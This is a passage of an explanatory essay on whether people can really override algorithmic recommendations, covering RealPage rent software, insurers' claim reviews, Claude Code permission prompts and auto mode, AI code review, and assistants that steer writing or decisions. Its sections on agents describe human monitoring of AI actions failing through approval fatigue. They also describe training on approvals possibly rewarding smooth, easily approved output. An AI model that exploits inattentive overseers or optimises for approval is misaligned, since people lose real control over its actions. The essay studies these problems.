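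A margin of 5 per cent is wide. On a rent of $2,000 it amounts to $100 a month, so a manager who turned down a $90 increase would still count as accepting it. The margin is also similar in size to the advantage RealPage advertised, since it said its software helped landlords outperform their competitors by 2 to 7 per cent.

The 1 per cent margin is too strict in some cases. Suppose a flat rents for $2,000, the software recommends $2,100 and partial auto-accept has a daily limit of 3 per cent. The software then sets the rent at $2,060 without human involvement. That rent is 1.9 per cent below the recommendation, so it counts as a rejection.

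In other cases the same margin is too loose. If the software recommends raising a $2,000 rent to $2,015, and the manager keeps it at $2,000 and writes down why, the rent differs from the recommendation by only 0.7 per cent, so her rejection counts as an acceptance. If most recommended changes are this small, even a manager who disagrees every morning will have a high acceptance rate for a while.

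The acceptance rate also misses the cumulative effect of earlier acceptances, a general point the complaint makes. Suppose a manager accepts a recommended increase from $2,000 to $2,020 on Monday. On Tuesday the software recommends $2,045, and she keeps the rent at $2,020. Her acceptance rate is 50 per cent, but a tenant who signs on Tuesday pays $20 more than the rent before Monday's recommendation.

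According to the complaint, a RealPage employee considered the gap between the recommended and final rent a better measure of influence than a count of acceptances. Auditors can also measure the gap between recommendation and final decision for other software. It distinguishes a manager who departs from the recommended rent by $25 from one who departs by $250. But it doesn't show what either would have charged without the software, and the override rates of bail judges have the same limitation.

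The software can also affect the rent after the manager has overridden it. After she enters a price for the floor plan, the software calculates each flat's rent based on the lease's start date and length. If many flats are likely to become vacant in twelve months, it charges more for a twelve-month lease to encourage tenants to choose another length. It makes no matching reduction for leases that would end when few flats are vacant.

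If the landlord uses a setting that RealPage strongly recommends, this calculation includes competitors' private data on when their leases expire. The Department of Justice concludes that competitors' data would still influence a landlord's rents even if the landlord overrode every recommendation. The override rate for floor plans would not measure this influence, however it is defined.

### What the settlement changes

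The government and RealPage proposed a settlement on 24 November 2025. Most of it limits the use of competitors' data, but the Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) also deals with the features that influence whether landlords follow a recommendation.

| Alleged feature | Term in the proposed settlement |
|---|---|
| Auto-accept with default limits of 3% a day and 8% a week | Users must set the limits themselves |
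| Written reasons and escalation for rejections | No product may prohibit, discourage or impede overriding in any way, but landlords may keep records of their decisions to override |
| Advisors who push for acceptance | RealPage may not reward landlords for accepting, or its own staff for getting them to accept |
| Recommendations that can exceed the top of the market range but not fall below the bottom | Users must be able to let recommendations go as far below the range as above it |

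The auto-accept term requires landlords to choose the limits themselves, so they can no longer end up with the defaults of 3 and 8 per cent by leaving the settings alone. But the term doesn't cap the limits, so a landlord can still choose to accept every recommendation automatically.

The proposed judgment bars any auto-accept feature that doesn't require users to set the limits individually. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) is less clear. It describes this term in one place as requiring each landlord to set the limits, and in another as requiring only that landlords be able to configure the feature, which the original software already allowed.

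The ban on impeding overrides could cover the lack of a bulk rejection button, though the text doesn't mention one. The exception for records was probably meant to let landlords track their own decisions, but a landlord could use it to keep asking managers for a written reason when they reject a recommendation and not when they accept one. The manager would face the same burden as before, imposed by her employer instead of RealPage.

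Pricing advisors may also still discuss rents and software settings with individual landlords, provided they don't use other landlords' private data. They could presumably still suggest wider auto-accept limits. It is less clear whether RealPage could reward them for persuading landlords to agree, because the ban covers rewards for getting landlords to accept recommended prices, and the limits only determine which prices a landlord accepts in future.

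The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a group that favours strict competition enforcement, objects that making the software's recommendations easier to override wouldn't stop it from raising rents. It gives the example of software that recommends a 20 per cent increase to every landlord in a market. If landlords expect their competitors to see similar recommendations, each may feel safe raising rents by 10 per cent. Every landlord would then have rejected the recommendation, but rents would still have gone up. The institute criticises the settlement for ignoring this gap between the recommended and final price.

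The example depends on landlords trusting their rivals to raise rents too, since a landlord who raised rents alone would risk losing tenants. But even a recommendation that is easy to reject can change what a landlord believes about the market or competitors. The settlement is meant to address this problem through its limits on data instead, but the institute doubts that they are strict enough.

Perlman (2026) reported in *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* on 1 May that the government had told the court the settlement fully resolved its concerns. The judge has since approved it, according to *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026), published on 19 May. As proposed, the settlement lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four, and a monitor checks RealPage's compliance for the first three. Approval means the judge found the settlement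 to be in the public interest, not that he found the allegations to be true.

According to The Real Deal's *RealPage settles antitrust lawsuit with DOJ* (2025), RealPage maintains that its data historically pushed rents down and expects the settlement to "bless" the legality of its products. Its chief executive said the company helps landlords make "informed, independent decisions".

North Carolina's claims were still active when the judge approved the federal settlement (WSOC-TV, *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*). RealPage argued that the settlement had made the states' claims pointless, and the states asked the court to reject that argument (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). The renters' private class action has ended in settlements of nearly $360 million, which a federal court in Tennessee approved (Strupp,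 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). That case didn't go to trial either, so no court has decided whether the true acceptance rate was closer to 45 or 85 per cent.

A later agreement with one of the landlords, Willow Bridge, gives narrower protection for rejecting recommended rents. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026), filed in July, would bar the company from using other firms' software that requires it to accept recommended rents or pays it to do so. This restriction would not cover software that only requires a written reason for each rejection. Willow Bridge would have the broader protection if it used RealPage's software, which must comply with RealPage's own settlement.

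### Targets and batches in health insurance

In the RealPage case, the alleged pressure came from a vendor whose customers could in principle ignore it, but employers can apply more direct pressure. In *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care* (2023), Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported on naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth. NaviHealth's software predicts how long an older patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. According to internal documents and former employees, managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 3 per cent of the predicted length, and later within 1 per cent. Employees who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal.

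For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1 per cent is less than five hours. A target this tight would leave no room for judgement if it applied to each patient. If it applied to an average, an employee with 20 such patients would have four spare days to share among them. Once those were used, any extra day for a patient who was recovering slowly would have to come from someone else's stay. Staff could still disagree with individual predictions, but they couldn't act on a belief that the software was generally too optimistic.

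UnitedHealth replied that it doesn't use the tool to make coverage decisions. It describes the prediction as a guide for families and care providers, and says that coverage depends on the patient's plan and the rules of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. The reply concerns formal authority, and it could be accurate even if the reported targets left employees with little real authority.

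A Senate subcommittee reported in *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) that UnitedHealth's insurance arm denied 10.9 per cent of requests for this kind of care in 2020 and 22.7 per cent in 2022. The rise fits the account of pressure on staff, but the company changed other parts of its review process during those years, so the figures can't show how much of the rise resulted from the predictions or the targets.

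Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in 2023. They allege that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal denials, and that more than 90 per cent of appealed denials were overturned. These figures reveal little about the denials that weren't appealed, because patients may appeal only when the mistake is obvious, or the people with the best cases may be too ill to try. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but let two proceed, both based on UnitedHealth's contracts with patients. The plaintiffs argue that the contracts promised that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions.

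Cigna, another American insurer, allegedly reviewed claims too quickly. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), by Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong of ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, describes software that checked each treatment against the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for it. Claims that didn't match went to company doctors, who could sign off on denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

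A doctor who wanted to approve one of these claims would first have had to open and read the file, which takes minutes. The imbalance is the same as in RealPage's bulk acceptance, but a batch button and a large pile of cases are enough to create it, even without any obstacle to rejecting the software's answer.

Cigna replied that the system speeds up payment for common, fairly cheap tests and treatments, and that it uses simple sorting, not artificial intelligence. It added that these reviews take place after treatment, so they don't prevent anyone from receiving care. Patients can still get an unexpected bill. If the list is accurate, looking at each file would add little. The average of 1.2 seconds makes it very unlikely that the doctors were exercising medical judgement in each case, but it doesn't show how many denials were wrong. Patients suing in California argue that their plans promised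 them that judgement. In March 2025, a federal judge allowed part of their case to proceed.

### How Poland's profiling system ended

The inquiries into Poland's job-centre software covered more than these lawsuits because public bodies could examine the whole system, not just the cases of people who sued. Outsiders learned from the inquiries that clerks changed fewer than 4 in 100 of the software's group assignments. Private companies rarely publish such figures.

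Clerks had so little time and worried so much about having to defend a change later that it didn't take a ban to discourage them from overriding the software. RealPage had a training manual that described high acceptance as the goal, but no such manual is known in this case, and the low override rate may have been unintended.

The system ended for a different reason. Poland's human rights commissioner challenged it before the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in June 2018 that parliament had to specify in a statute what personal data job centres could use for profiling. The government had set those rules in a ministerial regulation, and in 2019 it abandoned the system instead of writing a new legal basis for it.

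The ruling didn't depend on whether the clerks' review was meaningful. Parliament could have met the Tribunal's objection by putting the same 24 pieces of data into a statute, and clerks would still have had to give a reason whenever they changed a result but not when they accepted one.

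## Approval prompts and suggestions in AI agents and assistants

A clerk in a Polish job centre decided once per client whether to accept or change the group that the software had assigned. A programmer who uses an AI agent can face dozens or hundreds of such decisions in a day. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as reading files, editing them and running commands. Because some of these steps can do damage, many agents stop before them and show a permission prompt, which describes the next action and lets the user approve or reject it.

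Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, originally required user approval by default before every file change and shell command, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). A shell command is a typed instruction to the computer that can do anything from listing files to deleting them.

If the user ignores a permission prompt, the agent doesn't take the action, whereas in the Polish job centres the software's result stood unless the clerk changed it. But approving is the only answer that lets the work continue straight away, because an unanswered prompt holds it up and a user who rejects an action usually has to work out what the agent should do instead.

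### What users approve and what they reject

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents.

Anthropic concludes that many people approve commands by reflex, although it accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. The 97 per cent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many commands users should have rejected. The figure for plans is more useful, because it shows that users do object to some of what the product proposes. But a plan also gives them more to object to, such as the choice of method or a missing detail. Once they have approved a good plan, most of the commands that carry it out should be fine, so even a careful user could reject many plans and few commands.

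At a rejection rate of 3 per cent, someone who sees 100 prompts a day still refuses three of them. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported an approval rate of 93 per cent, so the rejection rate fell from 7 per cent to 3 per cent in under five months. The agent's commands may have improved, the mix of users may have changed, or people may have been reading less carefully.

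These percentages also exclude actions that triggered no prompt. Users can write an allow-rule, which gives standing permission for a certain kind of command. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written at least one for shell commands, and this share was growing by about a percentage point a week. About 5 per cent of users allowed any shell command, and another 43 per cent allowed any program in a language such as Python. Anthropic considers the two practically equivalent, since a Python program can do nearly anything that a shell command can.

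Nearly everyone who had written a rule had thus given the agent very wide permission. Some may not have realised this, because "run Python without asking" sounds much narrower than "run anything without asking". 25 per cent of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

All of these settings are forms of auto-accept, and they make the true override rate lower than 3 per cent. If rules automatically approve 100 of an agent's 200 actions and the user rejects 3 of the other 100, the user has overridden 1.5 per cent of all the actions. Unlike the RealPage clients whom advisors encouraged to widen their limits, most of these users apparently changed the settings on their own initiative, and the constant interruptions gave them a reason to.

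### A dangerous command among routine ones

To find out whether people read permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew that it was a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed.

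Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, stopped the command, with a sampling error of about 2 percentage points either way. About 17 per cent of testers who saw the command early in a session stopped it, compared with about 5 per cent of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

The obvious explanation for this drop is approval fatigue, developers' term for people paying less attention as they approve one harmless command after another, but some of it may come from differences between the testers, since each saw only one dangerous command. Somebody who approves everything without reading it will get through 50 prompts sooner than somebody who reads each one. Unless the vendor chose at random when to show the dangerous command, fast clickers may therefore be more common among the late cases. Anthropic doesn't mention how the vendor chose the timing.

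The testers also had less to lose than a programmer at work. They weren't working on their own projects, and a command that would wipe a company's database is harmless in a practice environment, so some may have noticed the danger and approved anyway. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care. It is hard to tell which effect is larger, so the figure of 13.6 per cent may not apply to real projects. Still, permission prompts would be a dependable safeguard only if that figure were wrong by a very wide margin.

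The results come from the company that makes the product, which used them to justify changing it. The published account also omits the share of harmless commands the same testers refused, so readers cannot tell whether the testers were distinguishing dangerous commands from safe ones or occasionally refusing at random.

The experiment's main limitation for the question of who really decides is that refusing was equally easy for every tester. Testing whether extra effort discourages refusal would have required making it harder for some testers to refuse and comparing the groups. This experiment shows inattention instead, because the testers who approved the command probably did not form an objection and then suppress it to save trouble. A more convenient reject button would hardly have helped them.

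Users may stop reading approval prompts carefully because checking them takes effort. Suppose that 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous and that reading a prompt properly takes 5 seconds. A user who reads every prompt spends about 83 minutes for each dangerous command found. That time is well spent if the command would have deleted a customer database, but not if it would have deleted a draft that takes ten minutes to rewrite. When both commands trigger the same kind of prompt, users can't easily save their attention for the more harmful one.

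### A new default

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which an automated check decides on each action and the user sees far fewer prompts. At first it was available only on Team plans and required an administrator's approval. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans (Hall, 2026, *PSA*). On 22 October Anthropic announced that it would also become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on those plans the following week.

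Users can return to manual approval by pressing two keys, and a default set by an administrator stays in place. People who had chosen another mode themselves may see one prompt asking whether to switch. Everyone else moves to auto mode unless they object. When the change was announced in August, large companies on Enterprise plans and customers who reach Claude Code through other cloud services still had to opt in, though Anthropic planned to change their default too.

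Anthropic presents this as removing a safeguard that had mostly stopped working. If people approve six out of seven dangerous commands, they have formal authority but very little real authority. In Anthropic's own test, the automated check stopped far more of the planted commands than the testers did. Among real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the test, because users had chosen their own mode, the flagged sessions were not a random sample, and an AI model judged the harm.

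Others describe the same change as a transfer of authority, as in Help Net Security's headline *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026). Vonk, who had switched to auto mode by choice two months earlier, points out in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (2026) that a default also applies to people who never thought about it. Since August, users who want the agent to ask before acting have had to opt out of auto mode, which was previously opt-in.

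Both descriptions are accurate, but they concern different actions. Users apparently had little control left to lose over dangerous commands. But people also reject commands that are merely unwanted, such as one that installs a tool they dislike or solves the problem in a clumsy way. The automated check is designed to prevent harm, not to stop these. Someone who used to reject three such commands a day will now discover them only in the finished work, if at all. Anthropic has not published a breakdown of the rejected 3 per cent, which would show how much real authority the prompts still gave people.

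Users can still reject plans and inspect the result, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Whether the new default gives users more or less control overall depends on whether they use the time they save for this kind of review. A drop in the 39 per cent rejection rate for plans would be a bad sign, unless the plans had also improved.

### Why approval wears people down

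Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the way companies currently build and deploy agents undermines effective human oversight. The position paper draws on earlier research and contains no new data. Users have to pursue a goal while supervising an agent that produces plans, commands and results faster than anyone can read them. Under this load, they resort to shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passed its automated tests. They also practise the underlying work less, so they become worse at judging it.

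The argument goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 about the ironies of automation. She argued that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, though the operator still has to step in when something unusual goes wrong. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this applies to AI agents, citing developers' own accounts of boredom and studies of other tasks, including one that measured brain activity in people writing essays. The evidence is stronger for a loss of attention within a session than for a lasting loss of ability. To the objection that people will adapt as they did with search engines, Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise.

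Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they don't measure whether it happens. Developers often treat approval as a sign that the system did well and may use it in further training. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make the next user less careful. Based on Anthropic's numbers, approvals would probably be a poor signal. If people approve 97 per cent of ordinary commands and 86 per cent of dangerous ones, an approval lowers the odds that a command is dangerous by only about 11 per cent. This figure is rough because it combines data from real users and paid testers.

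Proposed remedies include letting the agent do routine tasks freely and having it ask only about decisions that need human judgement, which would reduce the number of prompts. Others include planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, and dropping productivity targets that reward people for approving quickly.

### Code that arrives faster than people can read it

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to review at the company, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January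 2024 to April 2026.

The company roughly reached its target in the tenth month. By then, the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median length of a change had also risen from 35 to 61 lines. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

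The company had 310 pull requests at the end for every 100 at the start, so these percentages exaggerate any drop in the number of careful reviews.

| What human reviewers did | Out of 100 at the start | Out of 310 at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a comment | 39 | about 65 |
| Approved without a comment | 50 | about 145 |
| Did not review | 11 | about 100 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the median reviewer still commented on about three a month. Careful human review per person therefore stayed about the same while the amount of code grew, and silent approvals and automated reviews covered the rest. A reviewer who approves silently may still have read a good change carefully and had nothing to add.

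The reviewers at this company lost real authority without anyone making it harder for them to disagree. Like Aghion and Tirole's overloaded boss, they had no time to inform themselves. They also didn't let AI-written code through more readily than other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review and took about 20 per cent longer from the first review to completion.

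The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not against slower damage, because the reversal rate leaves out faults that people fix in other ways or haven't found yet. It could also mean that much of the lost human review had not been catching serious errors. The company was enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending on it, so other companies may see smaller changes. Developers chose how much to use the tools, which makes it hard to say how much of the growth the tools caused.

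Evidence from open-source projects is mixed on how closely people review AI-written code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests (proposed code changes) made by people working with AI were closed without explicit review. In that sample, 67.5 per cent came from contributors who did not own the code, and contributors with little ownership got approval faster and with less scrutiny than even core members. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), however, cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds with AI-generated code than with human code. Both can be true if reviewers examine some AI-written changes more thoroughly and never get to the others, because the average number of rounds counts only changes that were reviewed.

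### One question for many suggestions

An agent can ask fewer questions by combining several actions or suggestions into one prompt. Chat assistants do the same when they list improvements to a text and offer to apply them all. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that an agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all the changes together. This can make the changes easier to judge. For example, deleting a file looks alarming in a separate prompt, but not when it is shown next to the step that copied the file elsewhere.

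A single approval prompt for a batch of suggestions can force the user to accept bad ones to get the good ones. Suppose an assistant offers ten suggestions, and each good one is worth 1 point to the user while each bad one does 3 points of damage. If two are bad, the batch is worth 8 − 6 = 2 points, so a user who must accept or reject the whole batch will accept it, including two suggestions they know are wrong. If three are bad, the batch is worth 7 − 9 = −2 points, so the user will reject it and lose seven good suggestions. A separate button for each suggestion solves this problem, provided that the user reads the suggestions.

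Often they don't, and then the number of questions makes little difference, as in Tao and colleagues' experiment with students. One answer also covers many steps when a user reviews a plan in Claude Code, and people reject plans far more often than single commands. A plan appears before the work starts, so rejecting it wastes little, and it describes the work at a level where the user is likely to have an opinion. This timing and level of detail may matter more than the number of questions.

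### Suggestions that change what people write about

Some assistants show a suggestion as grey text at the cursor instead of asking a question. The writer can press a key to accept it or keep typing to turn it down, so overriding the software seems to take almost no effort.

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) studied how this kind of assistant affects people writing a short opinion on whether social media is good for society. The researchers interviewed 19 people straight after the task while replaying each person's session on screen, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions from an earlier experiment. In that experiment, 462 people wrote alone and the rest had an assistant based on GPT-3, an early language model. The researchers had instructed the assistant to argue either for or against social media. A suggestion appeared whenever the writer paused for about 2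 seconds.

People with the assistant took an average of 31 per cent of their text from it but finished only about 7.5 per cent sooner, apparently because they spent much of the time reading suggestions. In the interviews, they described being interrupted while they were still thinking. They went from asking themselves what they thought about social media to asking whether they agreed with the suggested sentence. Agreeing was easy because most of the suggestions were well written and not obviously false. One participant said that "suggestions are more like a default". Two reported that after a few good sentences they began accepting new ones without reading to the end.

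Writers could reject a suggestion without effort, but they then had to think of something else to write. Similarly, workers in the emissions experiment who marked a figure as wrong had to supply the right one.

To measure the effect on content, the researchers used language models to identify topics in the suggestions and essays, and two researchers merged the results into 20 topics. If a writer had seen at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the essay mentioned it were 3.97 times as high. In text that people had typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. For example, if one writer in five would mention a topic without seeing a suggestion on it, the first increase would raise that share to about half, and the second would raise it to 29 per cent.

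These two figures probably overstate the assistant's influence. It based its suggestions on what the person had already written, so someone who was going to write about addiction anyway would have received more suggestions about it. Comparing the groups avoids this problem. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than those who wrote alone, and people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. Bhat and colleagues deliberately gave the assistant a strong bias to make its effect visible, so an ordinary assistant may have a weaker effect.

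Most of the people interviewed felt in full control because they could change or delete anything. They controlled each sentence, but they had not chosen which ideas to consider. Some rejected a suggestion and then wrote against it, so the suggestion still determined their topic. A log of accepted and rejected suggestions would record these cases as overrides.

### Do assistants leave decisions to the user?

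A user can also ask an assistant to make the decision. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how 25 language models respond to such requests, along with five other behaviours that affect people's control over their own lives. It used 500 messages from imaginary users, written by GPT-4.1, for each behaviour. In the part on important decisions, the user asks the model to decide something like whether to quit a job, promises to act on the answer and gives a reason for not wanting to decide alone, such as stress. Another model, o3, graded each answer out of 10, deducting points for each fault on a list. A high score means the model left the decision to the user.

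The average score was 39.2 per cent of the available points. Anthropic's models scored 59.5 per cent, Google's 42.5, Meta's 30.3, OpenAI's 26.1 and xAI's 17.8. Models from the same company also differed widely, with OpenAI's ranging from 48.8 per cent for o3 to 2.1 for GPT-4.1-Mini. A typical answer expressed some hesitation but still recommended a course of action.

The grader, o3, was therefore also the OpenAI model that scored best in this part. To check the grading, Sturgeon and colleagues repeated most of it with three other models, including one from Google and one from Anthropic, and the ranking hardly changed. They also had 468 people assess 900 of the answers. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, o3's agreement with the average person was 0.58, while individual people's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32. The grades are therefore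 reasonably consistent, but people disagree a good deal about what supports a user's control.

The standard itself is also debatable. A friend who gives a clear recommendation when asked hasn't taken the decision away, and a model that refuses to commit itself may be unhelpful. The scores measure single replies to someone pleading with the model to decide. They don't show whether anyone would follow the advice, and the newest models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, date from 2025. Sturgeon and colleagues warn against using the results to rank models. Anthropic's models scored highest on leaving decisions to users but lowest on respecting a user's unusual values without steering them towards more conventional ones.

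Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million real conversations from the consumer version of Claude, all from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filtered out the clearly irrelevant ones, and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest on three measures, each on a scale from none to severe. One measure, which they call action distortion potential, is high if users hand over decisions or actions that depend on their personal values. The other two concern false beliefs and moral judgements.

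Severe cases of each kind occurred in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. In the most common form of action distortion, Claude wrote complete messages, often to a partner or an employer, and the user seemed to send them unchanged. Users occasionally returned to say they regretted it. About 270 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.018 per cent) contained signs that the user had acted against their own values. The paper describes this as a lower limit, because most people who regret a message have no reason to tell Claude.

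Anthropic's models did the grading, and two of the four researchers, including the lead author, worked at the company. More than 95 per cent of the models' ratings were within one level of the human rating. This is a lenient test on a scale with only four levels, since a grader who answered "mild" every time would be within one level of everything except "severe". The exact rates are therefore uncertain, although the conclusion that severe cases are rare would probably hold even with a fair amount of grading error.

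Moderate or severe cases of any kind ranged from about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle to less than 1 per cent of those about software development. The software figure is low partly because the definition classes help with technical tasks as harmless. A programmer who lets an agent run any command without asking for approval has handed over a great deal of control, but that wouldn't be counted as a case.

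Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion than to others. They may want someone else to decide, or they may be rating the answer before they find out how it works in practice. In either case, training an assistant on these ratings could make it take over more decisions. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model of the kind developers use to score answers during training. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it still sometimes gave a higher score to the answer that left the user with less control.

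## Dependence that builds up over months and years

A programmer can return Claude Code to manual approval by pressing two keys. But manual approval is of little use if the programmer can no longer judge the commands, if the company has reassigned the people who used to check them, or if its records and procedures only work with one vendor's product. These problems grow with use and make it harder to override a single output or to stop using the software.

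### Why a worse system stays in place

A customer faces a switching cost if changing suppliers means repeating an investment that works only with the current supplier. Farrell and Klemperer's *Coordination and Lock-In* (2006) gives equipment, a business relationship and the effort of learning a product as examples. It distinguishes learning costs from transactional ones. An office that learns a second program can return to the first without relearning it, but may have to pay to move its records each time. Some switching costs are purely contractual, such as losing a rebate for customers who stay.

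Suppose a rival offers an office a better scoring system, worth $10,000 more a year than the current one for the next five years. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the first year's gain is worth $9,091 today, the second year's $8,264, and so on down to $6,209 for the fifth, for a total of about $37,900. The office should switch if moving the records, retraining the staff and rewriting the procedures costs $30,000, but should keep the worse system if it costs $45,000, even if everyone there agrees the new one is better.

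Whether an office gains by switching systems can change simply because time passes. Suppose leaving costs nothing at first and $12,000 more with each year of use, while the rival's offer stays the same. After three years, leaving costs $36,000 and the office still gains a little by switching, but after four it costs $48,000 and the office stays. A fault reported in the first year is therefore much more likely to lead to a change of system than the same fault reported in the fifth.

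Economists have seldom measured switching costs directly. Farrell and Klemperer cite a study of US government agencies' mainframe purchases in the 1970s, which found that agencies tended to return to their existing vendor even after the researcher accounted for other reasons to prefer it. Another study estimated that changing banks cost Norwegian borrowers about 4 per cent of the loan. A third concluded that switching breakfast cereals costs a household $3.43, more than the price of any of the brands. These estimates are inferred from buyers' behaviour, and much of this research can't separate buyers who would find it expensive to leave from buyers who never looked at the alternatives.

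### Less power to demand a better override

In Farrell and Klemperer's simplest model, two identical vendors sell a system in two periods and can't commit to future prices. Serving the customer costs a vendor *c*<sub>1</sub> in the first period and *c*<sub>2</sub> in the second, and the customer must pay *s* to change vendors in between. In the second period, the rival offers its system at cost, so the current vendor can charge almost *c*<sub>2</sub> + *s* without losing the customer. Both vendors foresee this profit and compete for it by cutting the first price to *c*<sub>1</sub> − *s*. If each period costs $50,000 and *s* is $20,000, the customer pays $30,000 and then $70,000. The total is $100,000, the same as without switching costs.

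The model is about prices, so applying it to the design of an override screen is an inference. In the earlier example, a switching cost of $60,000 equals about $15,800 a year over five years. The current vendor can be worse than its rival by that much each year, through a higher price or a clumsier override, before the office gains by leaving. If the form for rejecting an output wastes $10,000 of staff time a year, the office can complain, but the vendor knows the office won't leave over it.

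Lock-in doesn't always lead to a bad form, though. If the vendor could fix the form for $2,000 a year and charge $8,000 more for the improved version, both sides would gain. The vendor has a reason to leave the form alone if it can't charge for the improvement or wants users to accept more recommendations, as the government alleged RealPage did.

The early discount may also go to the wrong people. In the simple model, the people who pay the high second price have already received the discount. Farrell and Klemperer note that the arrangement raises questions of fairness when these are different people. In a benefits office, the discount goes into the budget, while caseworkers fill in the form and claimants live with the uncorrected mistakes. In more realistic models, the early discount often doesn't make up for the later prices, and Farrell and Klemperer conclude that switching costs are on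 balance more likely to raise prices than to lower them.

An office has the most bargaining power before its first purchase, while vendors still compete for its business. That is the time to ask for a bulk rejection button or an exportable log of overrides, but an office that has never used the software may not yet know which of these it will need.

### What happens to skills that people stop using

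An organisation that negotiates over buttons and logs also needs reviewers who know when to use them. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) bases its argument about lost practice on the work of people who supervise automated industrial plants. An experienced operator who changes a setting by hand brings the process smoothly to the new level with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced operator overshoots and overcorrects, so the process swings around the target. This skill deteriorates without practice, and an expert who has only watched the controls for a long time may perform like a beginner. Operators also tend to take over because something has gone wrong, and they then need more skill than usual.

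Operators' knowledge of how the plant works fades too, because people learn it mainly by acting and seeing the result, and recall it more easily if they use it often. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Those who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who must immediately take over from a machine has to make decisions without this preparation.

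Bainbridge is also concerned about the next generation of operators. Many of the people who supervised automated plants in 1983 had once run them by hand, and the new systems relied on skills that later operators couldn't be expected to have. If that is right, an organisation may not notice a problem until its older staff retire. The same could happen in an office where the experienced caseworkers learned the job before the software arrived.

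As a remedy, Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or having them practise on a simulator. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they rarely have to step in. Some operators seem to have wanted the practice. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

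Her paper is an argument based on earlier research, and it doesn't measure how fast any particular skill fades. Steadying a chemical process also differs from deciding whether a risk score fits a family, so it's still unclear how large the problem is in office work.

### Colonoscopies before and after AI

The best-known recent measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. In an August 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues compared how well doctors at four Polish centres performed without the software before and after they started using it.

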